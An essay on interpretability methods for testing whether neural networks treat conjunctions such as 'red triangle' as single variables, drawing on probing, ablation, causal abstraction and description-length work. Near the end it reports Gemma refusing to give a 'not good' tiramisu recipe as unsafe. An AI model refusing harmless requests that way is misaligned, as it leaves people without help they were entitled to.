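Image studies usually remove patches, so their features are places in a picture and not properties like red. If a small red triangle fits inside one patch, hiding the patch removes its colour and shape together. The triangle's effect is then attributed to a single feature, even if the network responds only to the conjunction of red and triangular. A large triangle of any colour might cover three patches and produce a three-way interaction between them. To find a joint effect of red and triangular, the researcher has to change the colour and the shape separately.

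An interaction between objects can be misleading in a similar way. For a picture of a dog playing with a basketball, Kang and colleagues found that patches showing the dog and the ball had a positive joint effect on the model's description. They took this as a sign that the model understood the dog was playing with the ball. But the model may write "playing with" whenever a picture contains a dog and a ball. Testing it on a picture of a dog asleep beside a ball would help show which explanation is right.

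A deeper problem is that dividends depend only on the network's outputs. One network might have a neuron for red triangles, while another keeps colour and shape in separate neurons until a final threshold combines them. If the two networks give the same output for every picture, including the masked ones, all their dividends are identical. Transfer between inputs or networks therefore can't show which of the two we have.

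Zhang, Ren and Lou argue that interactions may be more fundamental than neurons because interactions transfer between models in a way that individual neurons do not. The comparison is not quite fair, because interactions are easier to match across networks. "Eyes and nose" refers to the same parts of a picture for every network, but there is no reason to expect neuron 37 in one network to match neuron 37 in another, so a researcher first has to work out which neurons correspond. Two networks that learn the same task should also have fairly similar dividends simply because they give similar answers.

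Chen and colleagues designed a network, HarsanyiNet, in which each hidden unit is active only if all the inputs it depends on are present. The dividend for a set of inputs is then a weighted sum of the activations of the units that depend on exactly that set, a correspondence that ordinary networks don't guarantee. Researchers can therefore compute exact Shapley values in a single run and trace a joint effect to particular units.

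If the network's output is treated as the unit, a stable interaction between red and triangle supports the description claim, because the two features together change the output by more or less than the sum of their separate effects, relative to the chosen baselines. The interaction also shows that the network combines the two somewhere between input and output. The variable claim requires this but also needs more evidence, because the combination may happen only in the last step, with no later layer to use it. An interaction alone does not support the concept claim. An AND interaction is by definition a list of features joined by "and", so it cannot show that the network has a concept that the phrase "red and triangular" leaves out.

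## Testing whether the network uses the conjunction as one variable

The claim that the network uses the conjunction as one variable needs evidence from inside the network. A successful linear probe for red triangles is the easiest such evidence to get, but it shows only that a layer contains the information, not that the network uses it. Probes also succeed very easily in large networks.

### Why a successful probe is weak evidence

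Three points in a plane that are not all on one line can be labeled "yes" or "no" in eight ways. For each of these, some straight line has all the yeses on one side and all the noes on the other. The same is true of d + 1 points in d dimensions if they are in general position (no three on a line, no four in a plane, and so on), with the line replaced by a *hyperplane*, its equivalent in more dimensions.

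The residual stream of the language model LLaMA-2-13B has 5,120 dimensions, so a probe on one of its layers can fit any labels, even random ones, on up to 5,121 inputs. Only the probe's accuracy on new inputs is therefore informative. Even then, some meaningless conjunctions can pass by chance because there are so many to test. A thousand features form 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs. If 1% of the meaningless pairs passed a test by chance, about 5,000 would pass.

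High accuracy on new inputs can also be misleading. In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, Marks (2024) gave LLaMA-2-13B statements about where cities are. Half the statements contained "not", and half began with "Alice:" and the rest with "Bob:". Marks then fitted a probe for the *exclusive or* (XOR) of "begins with Alice" and "contains 'not'", which is true when exactly one of the two holds. The model has no obvious use for this combination, but the probe was almost perfect on statements it had not seen. Marks got similar results for every pair of features tried.

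A successful linear probe for the XOR is more surprising than one for the conjunction, because no linear probe can get the XOR from a parts code. The best it can do is detect "one or both", which is right in three of the four cases. If a probe does recover the XOR, the activations must contain something beyond the sum of the parts. And if some weighted sum of the activations equals the XOR, another equals the exact conjunction, because A AND B = ½(A + B − A XOR B).

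Marks checked whether any large network would give this result by chance. After he shuffled the model's weights, probes could still detect "Alice" and "not", but the XOR probe's accuracy was no better than 75%. So the result depends on the trained weights, though the model may still not use the XOR.

One commenter suggested that the two features interfere with each other. Attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, may contribute to both features, so that the model represents "not" slightly differently when "Alice" is also present. A probe can detect even a small difference if it is consistent. Marks leaned towards a related explanation, in which the probe adds up many other features that each correlate weakly with the combination. Another commenter thought that some XORs might be useful, since combining other features with "not" could help a model handle negated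 sentences. But the XOR accounted for much less of the variation in the activations than "Alice" or "not", which is more consistent with a by-product than with a variable the model relies on.

The result may not generalize. In early tests with a different model and 100,000 product reviews, a commenter got over 90% accuracy for each feature but at most 75% for their XOR. Still, near-perfect accuracy is clearly possible for a combination with no obvious use, so similar accuracy for "red triangle" is very weak evidence that the network uses that conjunction.

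### Computing many conjunctions with few neurons

A network may also be able to compute many conjunctions without a separate neuron for each. If every pair of features has its own neuron, ReLU(A + B − 1), a thousand features need 499,500 neurons. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) proves that a network can compute these conjunctions with far fewer. The paper expands part of an earlier post, *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition*.

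In this design, each neuron reads a random selection of the features and is active whenever at least two of them are present. A single neuron's activity is therefore weak evidence for any particular pair. To detect red triangles, one averages the activity of all the neurons that read both red and triangle.

Suppose there are 100 such neurons, and each of the other features connects to 10% of them. A red triangle with no other features gives every neuron an activation of 1, so the average is 1. Something red and striped but not triangular activates only the ten or so neurons connected to the striped feature, so the average is 0.1. If red appears with ten such features instead of one, still without a triangle, the average rises to about 1, the same as for a red triangle. The design therefore works only when few features are present at once. Under that condition, the number of neurons grows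 roughly as m^(2/3) for m features, ignoring logarithmic factors, while the number of pairs grows as m².

Such neurons would look much like the ones Gurnee and colleagues found for "prime factors", which also fired for many unrelated combinations of words.

Hänni and colleagues also prove that a wide enough layer with random weights contains all the pairwise conjunctions. To see why, suppose each weight comes from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the ReLU is the only threshold. Suppose also that one group contains the neurons whose weights for red and triangle have the same sign, and another contains those whose weights have opposite signs. When only red is present, both groups have an average activation of about 0.40. When red and triangle are both present, the average is about 0.80 in the same-sign group and 0.33 in the other. The difference between the averages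 therefore detects red triangles, although nobody trained the network.

Hänni and colleagues conclude that a probe may detect a concept that the network never uses, and suggest that this could explain Marks's results. Marks's shuffled model counts against that explanation, because if it were right, a probe should have been able to read the XOR from that model too. But Hänni and colleagues' proof assumes a wide layer and few features present at once, and real text may not meet those conditions.

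It is also unclear how often training leads to this kind of computation. One toy network seemed to compute 100 functions with only 50 neurons. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traced the network's advantage to unintended mixing of inputs in the training labels, and the advantage disappeared when the mixing was removed.

### Harding's conditions for representation

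Whether a readable conjunction counts as a representation depends on what "representation" means. *Use and usability* (2026) compares how four fields use the word. In the weakest sense it describes, an internal state represents anything it carries information about. In this sense, a person's heart rate represents how excited or anxious they are, and a successful probe is enough to show that a layer represents red triangles.

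Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, asks for more. Based on criteria that many philosophers of cognitive science accept, a pattern of activations represents a property in a task if:

- it carries information about the property;
- the network uses that information to do the task; and
- it can misrepresent the property.

A probe tests whether a network's activations contain information about a property, but not whether the network uses it. To test for use, Harding proposes an ablation that makes probes for the property less certain but leaves probes for other properties unchanged. If the network uses the property, its output should then get worse in the expected way. For example, after "the man with the children", a model might give "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If ablating the singular/plural distinction changes this to 50% each, that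 is evidence that the model uses the distinction. If the model instead gives "was" 99% and "were" 1%, the verb is still singular, so the ablation has changed something else.

The test for misrepresentation is whether changing the representation suspected of causing an error improves the model's output. Suppose a model wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it has treated "waltzes" as a verb. If the suspicion is right, changing the activations so that probes classify the word as a noun should improve the model's judgement. Similarly, if a network misclassifies an orange triangle as a warning sign while its red-triangle unit is active, reducing the unit's activation should remove the error.

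Harding's test for use needs adapting for conjunctions, because it requires an ablation to make every plausible probe for the property less certain. The ablation should leave the red and triangle directions intact, but then it will not affect a "red triangle" probe that simply adds them. A better test is to choose the unit that supposedly carries the conjunction and measure how much of the joint effect depends on it.

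### Switching the unit off and on

Suppose red alone adds 1 to the score for "warning sign", triangle alone adds 1, and both together add 5. The interaction contrast, or excess, is then 5 − 1 − 1 = 3. A researcher switches off the red-triangle unit and measures all four cases again. Here are three possible results:

| Unit | Neither | Red | Triangle | Both | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working normally | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
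| Off, carried all of the excess | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Off, carried a third of the excess | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Off, carried a third and the separate effects | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

If the joint effect falls from 5 to 2, with red and triangle still adding 1 each, the unit carried the whole excess. If it falls only to 4, the unit carried a third, and the rest reaches the output by another route. In the bottom row, the joint effect also falls to 2, but mostly because red and triangle have lost their separate effects, which is why it is important to measure all four cases.

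Researchers can switch a unit off by setting it to zero or to its average value. The choice doesn't affect the excess if later layers only add the unit's contribution, because a constant added to all four cases cancels out. It can matter if later layers apply a threshold, so both are worth trying.

Ablation tests whether the joint effect depends on the unit. The researcher can also test whether the unit can produce the effect by showing the network a red square and setting the unit to its usual value for a red triangle. If the unit produces the whole excess, the score should rise from 1 to 4, but not to 5, because the triangle's separate effect is still missing.

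The network should also treat the red square as a red triangle in other tasks that depend on the conjunction. If it normally answers "slow down" for a red triangle, it should now give that answer for the red square. But when asked how many corners the shape has, it should still answer four. An answer of three would suggest that the unit also encodes the shape, and that its effect on "warning sign" may come partly from that.

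If nothing changes, the unit may be a by-product, or later layers may detect the shape again before using it. If something changes, the researcher should compare the change with the effect of moving the activations equally far in random directions, a baseline Harding recommends for judging side effects.

### Swapping values between inputs

A more systematic test uses *interchange interventions*. The researcher runs the network on one input, records a unit's value, and uses it to replace the unit's value in a run on a different input. Unlike zero, this is a value the unit actually takes.

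These swaps can test a complete hypothesis about how a network computes its answer. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses the example of deciding whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. A pair of diamonds and a pair of smiling faces get "yes", because both pairs match. So do a square with a circle and a smile with a frown, because neither pair matches. A natural hypothesis is that the network computes one variable for whether the left pair matches and another for whether the right pair matches, then compares the two.

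The hypothesis is a *causal abstraction* of the network if interventions on the network always have the results that the hypothesis predicts. Suppose the input picture shows two diamonds and two smiling faces. A researcher replaces the network's value for the left pair with the value from an input where the left pair doesn't match. The hypothesis predicts that the answer will change to "no", even though the picture still shows two matching pairs.

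A variable in the hypothesis need not correspond to one neuron. In a small network that Geiger and colleagues built by hand, two neurons compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁), where x₁ and x₂ are the two objects in a pair. The objects match when the two activations are equal, so checking for a match requires both neurons. In a trained network, earlier work by Geiger and others failed to match the variables to sets of neurons. They succeeded after rotating the layer's axes, so the variables lay along directions that didn't line up with individual neurons.

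Under the one-variable hypothesis, the network should answer "warning sign" for a red square if the unit's value is replaced with its value for a red triangle. It should stop giving that answer for a red triangle if the unit's value is replaced with its value for a red square. Values from a blue triangle or a blue square should have the same effect as the value from a red square, since none of the three is both red and triangular.

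This last prediction is particularly useful because it helps distinguish a conjunction from a plain sum. A direction that adds red and triangle has a value of 2 for a red triangle, 1 for a red square or a blue triangle, and 0 for a blue square. Replacing the red triangle's value with 1 would lower the score by a different amount than replacing it with 0, unless a later threshold hid the difference. If the three replacements have different effects, the unit carries information about which part is missing, and "red and triangular" does not fully describe what it passes on.

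### Shapes with made-up names

In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, Lovering and Pavlick (2022) ran tests of this kind on networks that had learned composite concepts. They drew pictures in 18 categories, each combining one of three layouts, one of three shapes and one of two outlines. They gave the categories invented names, such as "dax" for ovals in a horizontal layout with clean edges, and "blick" for the same arrangement with rectangles instead of ovals. They tested five image networks, three of which had already been trained on large sets of pictures.

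Their tests came from Fodor's later work on concepts. For *groundedness*, they changed one property of a picture and checked whether the name changed accordingly. The models were correct about 98% of the time. For *reuse*, they trained a probe for a part, such as "vertical", on some categories and tested it on others. Accuracy was around 75% when training used only one category per part, and higher with more. For *modularity*, they removed the layout from the activations and checked whether probes could still detect shape and outline. The probes mostly could.

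All the models failed the test for *causality*. After the researchers removed the layout, a classifier for the names should have identified the layout only at chance, about a third of the time, but its accuracy stayed far higher.

Lovering and Pavlick suggest that the networks might represent a combination such as "oval and horizontal" as a separate symbol from "oval" and "horizontal", and that the classifier might use only the combined symbol. That would support the existence of conjunctive variables. But they also say that the ablation may have failed, which seems more likely. Their method finds the direction that best separates the layouts, removes the variation in activations along it, then repeats. The main results are from a single round, which could easily leave information about the layout in other directions. More rounds damaged all the properties, including those the researchers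 wanted to keep.

The classifier was also linear, so it could identify a "dax" from its parts even if the network had no combined symbol for it. Calculating the interaction contrast of the activations would test for such a symbol more directly.

Lovering and Pavlick then examined the networks layer by layer. Probes could recognise the parts in earlier layers than the complete categories, as one would expect if a network builds composites from parts. If the network labels a picture from its parts, mistaking an oval for a rectangle should make it label a "dax" as a "blick". But in most of the networks, errors on individual pictures didn't match in this way until the final layer. Lovering and Pavlick treat this as inconclusive, since a probe and a classifier that are both guessing will often disagree.

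### Texas, capitals and Austin

The best-known example of two features combining inside a language model is in Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025). The researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They replaced parts of the model with sparse, easier-to-interpret features and drew an *attribution graph*, which shows how much each feature contributed to others and to the answer.

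In the graph, "Dallas" activates features for Texas, and "capital" activates features that make the model name a capital. The "Texas" and "say a capital" features both raise the score for Austin, directly and through a group of "say Austin" features. The graph also has a shortcut from "Dallas" to "say Austin".

Because the graph describes the replacement model and not the original, Lindsey and colleagues also intervened on the original model. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, a summary of the work, describes an intervention on a different prompt, "the opposite of small is". When the researchers swapped the values representing "antonym" for ones representing "synonym", the model answered "little".

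A model can answer "Austin" without a unit for "Texas and capital", which is what "say Austin" looks like. Suppose "Texas" adds 2 to the scores of Austin, Dallas and Houston, and "say a capital" adds 2 to the scores of Austin, Sacramento and Albany. Austin scores highest, with 4, even though the two effects only add and the excess is zero. The model needs both facts to answer correctly, but it can add their effects at the very end.

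The graph's features come from a learned dictionary, so some could be composed latents. Arora and colleagues avoided this problem by repeating the study using the neurons of another model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They found 257 neurons that contributed substantially to the Texas answer and selected 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These 23 formed six groups that matched Anthropic's: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

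They then multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4. Changing any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. When they suppressed the "Texas" neurons, for example, the model named the capitals of other states. Varying a single "say a capital" neuron from zero to twice its normal activation also changed the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions.

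The single-neuron result is more convincing than the group results because it comes from a whole set of questions and needed no extreme activations. For the groups, the researchers chose both the neurons and the multipliers, which makes a change in the answer easier to find. Even so, the model keeps naming capitals when "Texas" is suppressed, and its answers still concern the right state when "say a capital" is suppressed. This is good evidence for the parts, which the model seems to use as separate variables.

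The evidence that "say Austin" acts as a single variable for the conjunction of "Texas" and "say a capital" is weaker. A researcher could test this by suppressing "Texas", "say a capital", both and neither, and calculating the excess in the score for Austin, which is the joint effect of the two features minus the sum of their separate effects. The researcher would then repeat the measurements with the "say Austin" neurons held fixed. If the first measurements show no excess, there is nothing for a conjunctive variable to explain. If they show an excess and it survives in the second set, it reaches the output by direct routes that bypass "say Austin". The shortcut from "Dallas" complicates the test because it could activate "say Austin" without the "Texas" features.

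### Backup pathways

An ablation can fail to change the output even though the network normally uses the unit. When researchers switch off one component of a language model, others sometimes become more active and compensate, which is known as the hydra effect. For instance, a network might have two red-triangle units, and a later layer might use whichever is more active. Switching off either one alone would leave the excess of 3 unchanged, but switching off both would remove it.

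A negative result from ablating one unit is only weak evidence against the claim that the network uses the conjunction as one variable, because other components may compensate for the missing unit. If later components compensate by responding to the ablation, the researcher can hold them at their original values while ablating the unit. If two units carry the conjunction in parallel, the researcher has to ablate both together, and the pair is then what carries the variable.

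Arora and colleagues use a measure that helps detect backups outside a proposed set of neurons. They fix each neuron in the set at its average value and check whether the model still favours the right answer. If it does, other neurons can do the same job. They also fix everything outside the set to see whether the set is enough. For choosing between singular and plural verbs, about 200 neurons came close to a perfect result on both measures, so backups elsewhere seem to matter little in that task.

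### Unnatural activations

Interventions can also put a network into a state that no input would produce, and its behaviour in that state may not be a good guide to how it normally works. Arora and colleagues cite this as a drawback of setting neurons to zero, and use average values for their main results. Interchange interventions on a single unit reduce this risk further, because every value comes from a real input.

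For conjunctions, however, the problem does not go away completely. The red-triangle unit is normally on only when the red and triangle units are both on. Activating it for a red square creates a combination that the network has never produced, even if each value is realistic by itself. But we can't tell whether the conjunction or its parts have the effect without separating them.

The natural mistakes in Harding's test for misrepresentation are a good way to avoid this problem. If the unit sometimes responds to an orange triangle or a red arrowhead, the researcher can compare the network's answers when the unit makes this mistake and when it doesn't, without changing any activations. These mistakes may be rare, and whatever causes them may also affect the rest of the network, so the comparison works best alongside an intervention.

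Very small interventions can also fail because the network may correct them as errors. Hänni and colleagues cite weak evidence for this from experiments on GPT-2 Small, in which slight changes to the activations hardly affected the output. Raising a red-triangle unit by a tenth of its normal range may therefore leave the output unchanged, even if the network relies on that unit. It is better to increase the unit gradually to its normal value for red triangles and report the output at each step.

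### More than one explanation

Even a perfect set of interventions may fit several accounts of what a network computes. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit for the matching-pairs task that computes its answer directly from all four objects. The circuit also has a variable for whether the left pair matches, but this variable doesn't affect the answer. Redefining the variables and allowing more complicated interventions can turn this circuit into the version that compares the left pair with the right. Geiger and colleagues ask whether the original circuit should then count as using that method, and note that looser rules for matching variables to a network risk allowing too many claims about what the network represents.

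Probes don't help us choose between such accounts. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) points out that different mechanisms can produce identical probing accuracies.

Errors raise a similar problem. Suppose a unit works perfectly as a variable for "red and triangular", except that it also responds to one orange triangle. Strictly, the network implements "red and triangular, or that orange triangle". Geiger and colleagues accept this but think the simpler description may still explain more, for example if a larger system treats the response to the orange triangle as a mistake and tends to correct it. Without some preference for simpler descriptions, a network could never misrepresent anything, because each error would become part of the definition.

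For conjunctions, the most useful restriction is to allow only linear changes of variables, such as rotating a layer's axes. If the interaction contrast of a layer's whole activation vector is zero, then it is zero along every direction in that layer, and no rotation can create a conjunction. A non-linear change of variables can create one, as a sparse autoencoder's threshold can. Small networks sometimes store a variable in a non-linear form, and the restriction could cause researchers to miss it, but in 2025 Geiger and colleagues knew of no such case in a pretrained large language model. Researchers should also choose the direction using one set of pictures and test the swaps on another, to rule out a lucky fit.

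## Deciding whether the conjunction needs a name of its own

Suppose a red-triangle unit has passed every test so far. By the paraphrase test, a name like "redtri" is still only an abbreviation if "red and triangular" describes the unit completely. A separate name needs a further reason. It might cover something the parts leave out, it might shorten the description of the network, or other people and models could learn and use it.

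### Pet fish and chess

A typical pet is a cat or a dog, and a typical fish is a cod or a trout. But a typical pet fish is a goldfish or a guppy, which is not much like any of these. Osherson and Smith raised this example in 1981, as Hampton (2017) recounts in *Compositionality and Concepts*, and it has become a standard problem for *prototype theory*. According to that theory, a concept is a summary of its typical members' features, and a thing falls under the concept if it has enough of those features.

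Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore think the pet fish example refutes prototype theory. They argue that people can understand endlessly many new phrases, so the meaning of a phrase must follow from its words and how they are put together. The prototype of a pet fish doesn't follow from the prototypes of pets and fish, so they conclude that concepts can't be prototypes. In *The Red Herring and the Pet Fish* (1996), they argue that prototypes fail to combine in even the most trivial cases, not only in fairly exotic ones as others had suggested.

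In a 1988 experiment on how people combine concepts, Hampton asked 36 people which of 43 recreational activities were sports and which were games. Four weeks later, they judged which were "sports which are games" or "games which are sports". If "which are" just means "and", people should accept only the activities they had put in both categories. But they also accepted 54% of the sports they had not counted as games and 25% of the games they had not counted as sports. *Overextension in Verb Conjunctions* gives the example of people who deny that chess is a sport but still call it a sport which is also a game.

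Carelessness doesn't explain this, because people made the opposite mistake, rejecting an activity they had put in both categories, only 11% of the time. The result also didn't change when Hampton added enough activities to make "yes" the expected answer half the time instead of a quarter. It held for six other pairs of categories, and later studies found it in combinations of verbs.

Hampton's explanation is that people pool the features of the two concepts. Suppose sports and games have three typical features each, and an activity needs at least two of the three to qualify. To judge whether something is a "sport which is a game", people pool all six features and require at least four. An activity with three sport features and one game feature then counts, although it has too few game features to be a game. Of the 64 possible combinations of features, 16 have at least two from each concept,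 and the pooled rule accepts those 16 and six more. So the model predicts that people will include extra activities without excluding any that are both sports and games, which is roughly what they did.

In this model, people break the rule "A and B", but their answers still depend only on the features of A and B. Calling chess a sport which is a game is therefore weak evidence that the conjunction has new content. A unit can break the rule in the same way. Suppose it fires when the strengths of red and triangle add up to more than 1, and a researcher counts each feature as present above 0.5. A bright red guitar pick might score 0.9 for red and 0.3 for triangle. The unit fires even though the pick doesn't count as a triangle, and the two strengths are enough to predict this.

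Attributes that belong to neither part are better evidence that a conjunction needs its own name. When Hampton asked people to list attributes, pets which are birds lost some attributes of pets, such as being cuddly, and some of birds, such as flying south in winter. They gained others, such as living in cages and talking. People presumably learned about cages from seeing pet birds, since they couldn't work it out from "pet" and "bird" alone. But such new attributes seem to be exceptions. An attribute's importance to the parts predicted its importance to the combination with a correlation of about 0.8, close to the ratings' reliability of 0.85.

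Fodor and Lepore's argument also suggests a reply to the cage example. Perhaps living in a cage is just something people know about pet birds, and the concept is still nothing more than "pet" and "bird". This seems right for someone who would count the same things as pet birds with or without that knowledge. It's less clear whether it's right when the knowledge changes which things people include.

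### Content that the parts leave out

We can test whether a unit has content beyond its part features by trying to predict its activation from them. For a red-triangle unit, we record the strengths of the red and triangle features on many inputs and fit the best prediction of the unit's activation, allowing for thresholds and for the product of the two strengths. If the prediction works on new inputs, the unit responds to nothing beyond red and triangle, even if a plain "and" doesn't quite describe how it combines them.

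The most informative inputs match in their strengths of red and triangle but differ in other ways, such as a slice of watermelon and a warning sign. If the unit responds to the sign but not the watermelon, no function of those two strengths describes its response.

The same comparison applies to the unit's effects. The researcher can activate the red and triangle units together while holding the red-triangle unit at its resting value, then activate the red-triangle unit as well. If only the second step makes the network more likely to mention danger, the red-triangle unit has an effect that the other two do not. "Red and triangular" may still perfectly describe when it fires, as with pet birds and cages.

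Generalisation is a further test. One could train the network a little more on a new fact about some of the things that activate the unit, for instance that painted red triangles now mean "wet floor". If the network then gives the new answer for a black-and-white warning sign but not for the watermelon, it is grouping things in a way that "red and triangular" doesn't capture. (The comparison needs other black-and-white signs as controls, because the new answer might spread to anything that looks like a sign.)

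In all these tests, an unexplained response may only mean that the researcher chose the wrong parts. If adding "on a sign" to red and triangle makes the prediction accurate, the unit may be a conjunction of three features, which calls for a longer phrase rather than a new concept. Since a critic could keep adding parts indefinitely, each added part should be a feature the network already has, and it should improve predictions on inputs the researcher did not use to choose it. If every new batch of pictures requires another clause, a separate name is the better choice.

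### The price of a dictionary entry

Even a name that adds no content may be worth having if it makes descriptions shorter. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat a sparse autoencoder as a way to send a network's activations to a friend. The sender transmits the decoder once and then, for each input, says which latents are active and how strongly. The *description length* is the total number of bits this takes. Among SAEs that are accurate enough, they recommend the one with the shortest description, following what statisticians call the minimum description length principle. Leaving out the decoder, the cost per input is at most about

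L₀ × (B + log₂ D)

Here L₀ is the number of active latents, B is the number of bits used to record each active latent's strength, and D is the size of the dictionary, so log₂ D is the number of bits needed to identify one latent. For a GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 latents, 65 of them active and 7 bits per strength, the total is 65 × (7 + 14.6), or about 1,405 bits per token. Sending the layer's 768 activations directly at the same precision takes 5,376 bits.

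At the other extreme, a dictionary could have an entry for every possible text of 128 tokens. Only one entry would be active at a time, but identifying it would take 1,999 bits, plus 7 for its strength, or 2,006 in total. (The paper gives 13,993, apparently because it multiplies 1,999 by 7 instead of adding them.) The ordinary SAE still has the shortest description, though by a smaller margin than the paper suggests, and it is the only one of the three that loses information.

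The same principle gave sensible results on images of handwritten digits. Ayonrinde and colleagues trained SAEs of different widths and sparsities to the same accuracy. The SAE with the shortest description had latents for pen strokes that several digits share. Wider, sparser SAEs had latents that looked like whole digits, which are conjunctions of many strokes. Narrower ones had latents for small fragments.

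We can use this arithmetic to count the bits that a name for red triangles would save and use. Take a dictionary of 1,024 latents that are either on or off. Naming one latent takes 10 bits, so naming red and triangle separately takes 20. A single entry for the pair saves 10 bits whenever both are present, but defining the entry also takes bits.

| New entry | Cost of adding it | Joint uses to cover the cost |
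|---|---|---|
| Defined as "red and triangle" | 2 × 10 = 20 bits | 2 |
| Its own direction, 768 numbers at 8 bits each | 6,144 bits | 615 |

The 20-bit entry is an abbreviation. It saves more bits than it takes up after very few uses, but it adds no information about red triangles beyond its definition. The 6,144-bit entry is worth storing only if its direction contains something that red and triangle lack, since otherwise the 20-bit entry does the same job. An ordinary SAE can't store the 20-bit entry. It stores every direction in full, including directions that are exactly the sum of two others, so we can't tell which kind of entry a red-triangle latent is from the fact that the SAE benefits from it.

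Both amounts are also tiny next to the amount of data. Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion activations, so 615 uses would be about one in 13 million. A bigger dictionary also makes every name longer, which matters more. With 1,025 entries instead of 1,024, each name takes 0.0014 extra bits. If 20 latents are active on a typical input, that adds 0.028 bits per input, and the new entry saves bits overall only if red triangles appear in at least one of every 355 or so inputs. A code that gives rare entries longer names would relax this limit.

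Ayonrinde and colleagues work through a case where the code takes account of how common each latent is. Suppose red and triangle are each present on 10% of inputs. With one latent for each, the description takes 0.94 bits per input. The alternative is to have latents for "red only", "triangle only" and "red triangle". This takes 0.95 bits if the two features are independent, and so occur together on 1% of inputs, but 0.86 bits if they occur together on 5%. The two descriptions are equally long when the features occur together on about 2.5% of inputs. The alternative always has fewer active latents on average, so minimizing description length adds the conjunction in fewer cases than maximizing sparsity does.

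Even at 5%, though, we can get a short description without a latent for red triangles. We could send "red" first and then "triangle", using a code for "triangle" that depends on whether red is present. That takes 0.85 bits, and with ideal codes it never takes more bits than a code with a red-triangle latent. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest a similar code for hierarchies, in which the sender mentions "bird" only if "animal" is active. So the saving shows that red and triangle are correlated, which may be only a fact about the pictures.

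Their paper contains a better argument for naming some conjunctions. They require explanations to have *independent additivity*, which means that someone who understands each latent separately also understands them in combination. Suppose again that red adds 1 to the score for "warning sign", triangle adds 1, and the two together add 5. Someone with a list of only red and triangle would predict 2 and have to remember an exception. Adding a line for "red triangle" worth 3 makes the list additive again. Only pairs whose combined effect differs from the sum of their separate effects need such a line.

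### Common in the data or useful to the network

How much a conjunction's own entry shortens the description depends mostly on how common the conjunction is in the data, whether or not the network uses it. A network that only has to recognise faces might be given images with thousands of red triangles in the background and use none of them. A self-driving car might need to brake for a combination that occurs once in a million images. In the example with 1,024 latents, an entry for that combination would save 10 bits per million inputs but add about 28,000 bits to the description.

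Ayonrinde and colleagues offer a partial solution, which is to require that substituting the SAE's reconstructions for the original activations has little effect on the model's predictions, rather than requiring the reconstructions to be accurate. The description can then leave out anything that doesn't affect those predictions. But every bit still counts towards the description's length, so naming a rare combination still seems to save too few bits to be worthwhile.

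Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, rank latents by use instead. At each token, they multiply a latent's activation by how much the model's next-token loss would change with a small step along the latent's direction. They keep the smallest set of latents that accounts for 90% of the total, train a new SAE with those latents' encoder weights fixed, and repeat. They did this seven times for one layer of Gemma-2-2B, with about 65,000 latents per SAE, and ended up with 197 latents selected in both of the last two rounds.

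This is closer to what we want, but it is a poor test of conjunctions. The effect of a small step along the diagonal between red and triangle is a scaled sum of the effects of steps along red and along triangle, so a composed latent can score well because its parts matter separately. The score also still depends on frequency, because it is a high percentile of the latent's values across tokens, such as the 99th. At the 99th percentile, a latent that is active on fewer than 1% of tokens scores zero, however important it is when it's active.

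For a conjunction, it would be better to count only the inputs on which switching off the unit removes some of the joint effect. Each of the 615 uses in the table would then have to be a case where the network uses the unit. This count takes a lot of computation, since each input needs the four-way comparison with and without the unit, but a few thousand inputs would be enough to distinguish a common by-product from something the network relies on.

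### Teaching a model a new word

Names are also for communicating, so we can ask whether people can learn and use the new one. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people and AI systems need new words for each other's concepts. They assume, without trying to prove it, that the two see the world differently. They argue that a new word makes people less likely to read too much into a familiar one. OpenAI researchers found a "sentiment neuron" whose activation tracked whether a text was positive or negative. A made-up name would remind people that what it tracks probably differs from human ideas of sentiment. Similarly, calling a unit "redtri" leaves open whether it fires for watermelon, while "red triangle" suggests that it does.

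They also discuss the objection that we already have all the words we need, and concede a lot to it. Any concept may be describable in existing words, but the description could be long, which would make it hard to build on. The word "house" lets us make "houseboat" and "courthouse". This is a good reason to coin abbreviations, but it doesn't show that the network has a concept that a phrase can't express.

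Their method adds a word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only the vector that represents it. The rest of the model stays frozen, so it behaves as before unless someone uses the word. In one experiment, the word stood for answers that Google's model Gemma itself would score highly. Gemma wrote and scored several answers to each question, and they trained the word's vector to favour the highest-scoring answer over the lowest.

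When Hewitt and colleagues asked for answers that were "extremely" good in this sense, Gemma rated its own answers 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when they asked for "extremely not" good answers. The difference is modest, but the training had never paired the word with "not". The experiment also showed that, by its own standards, Gemma's worst answers were often refusals. When asked for a "not good" tiramisu recipe, for example, it refused to provide unsafe recipes.

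In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained words for seven behaviours in a newer, small Gemma model, including flattery, wrong answers and single-sentence answers. They trained each word on 2,100 examples of its behaviour. On 100 new questions, the words closed an average of 92% of the gap between the model's usual behaviour and the examples. The word for long answers closed only 36%, and the other six closed 95% to 105%.

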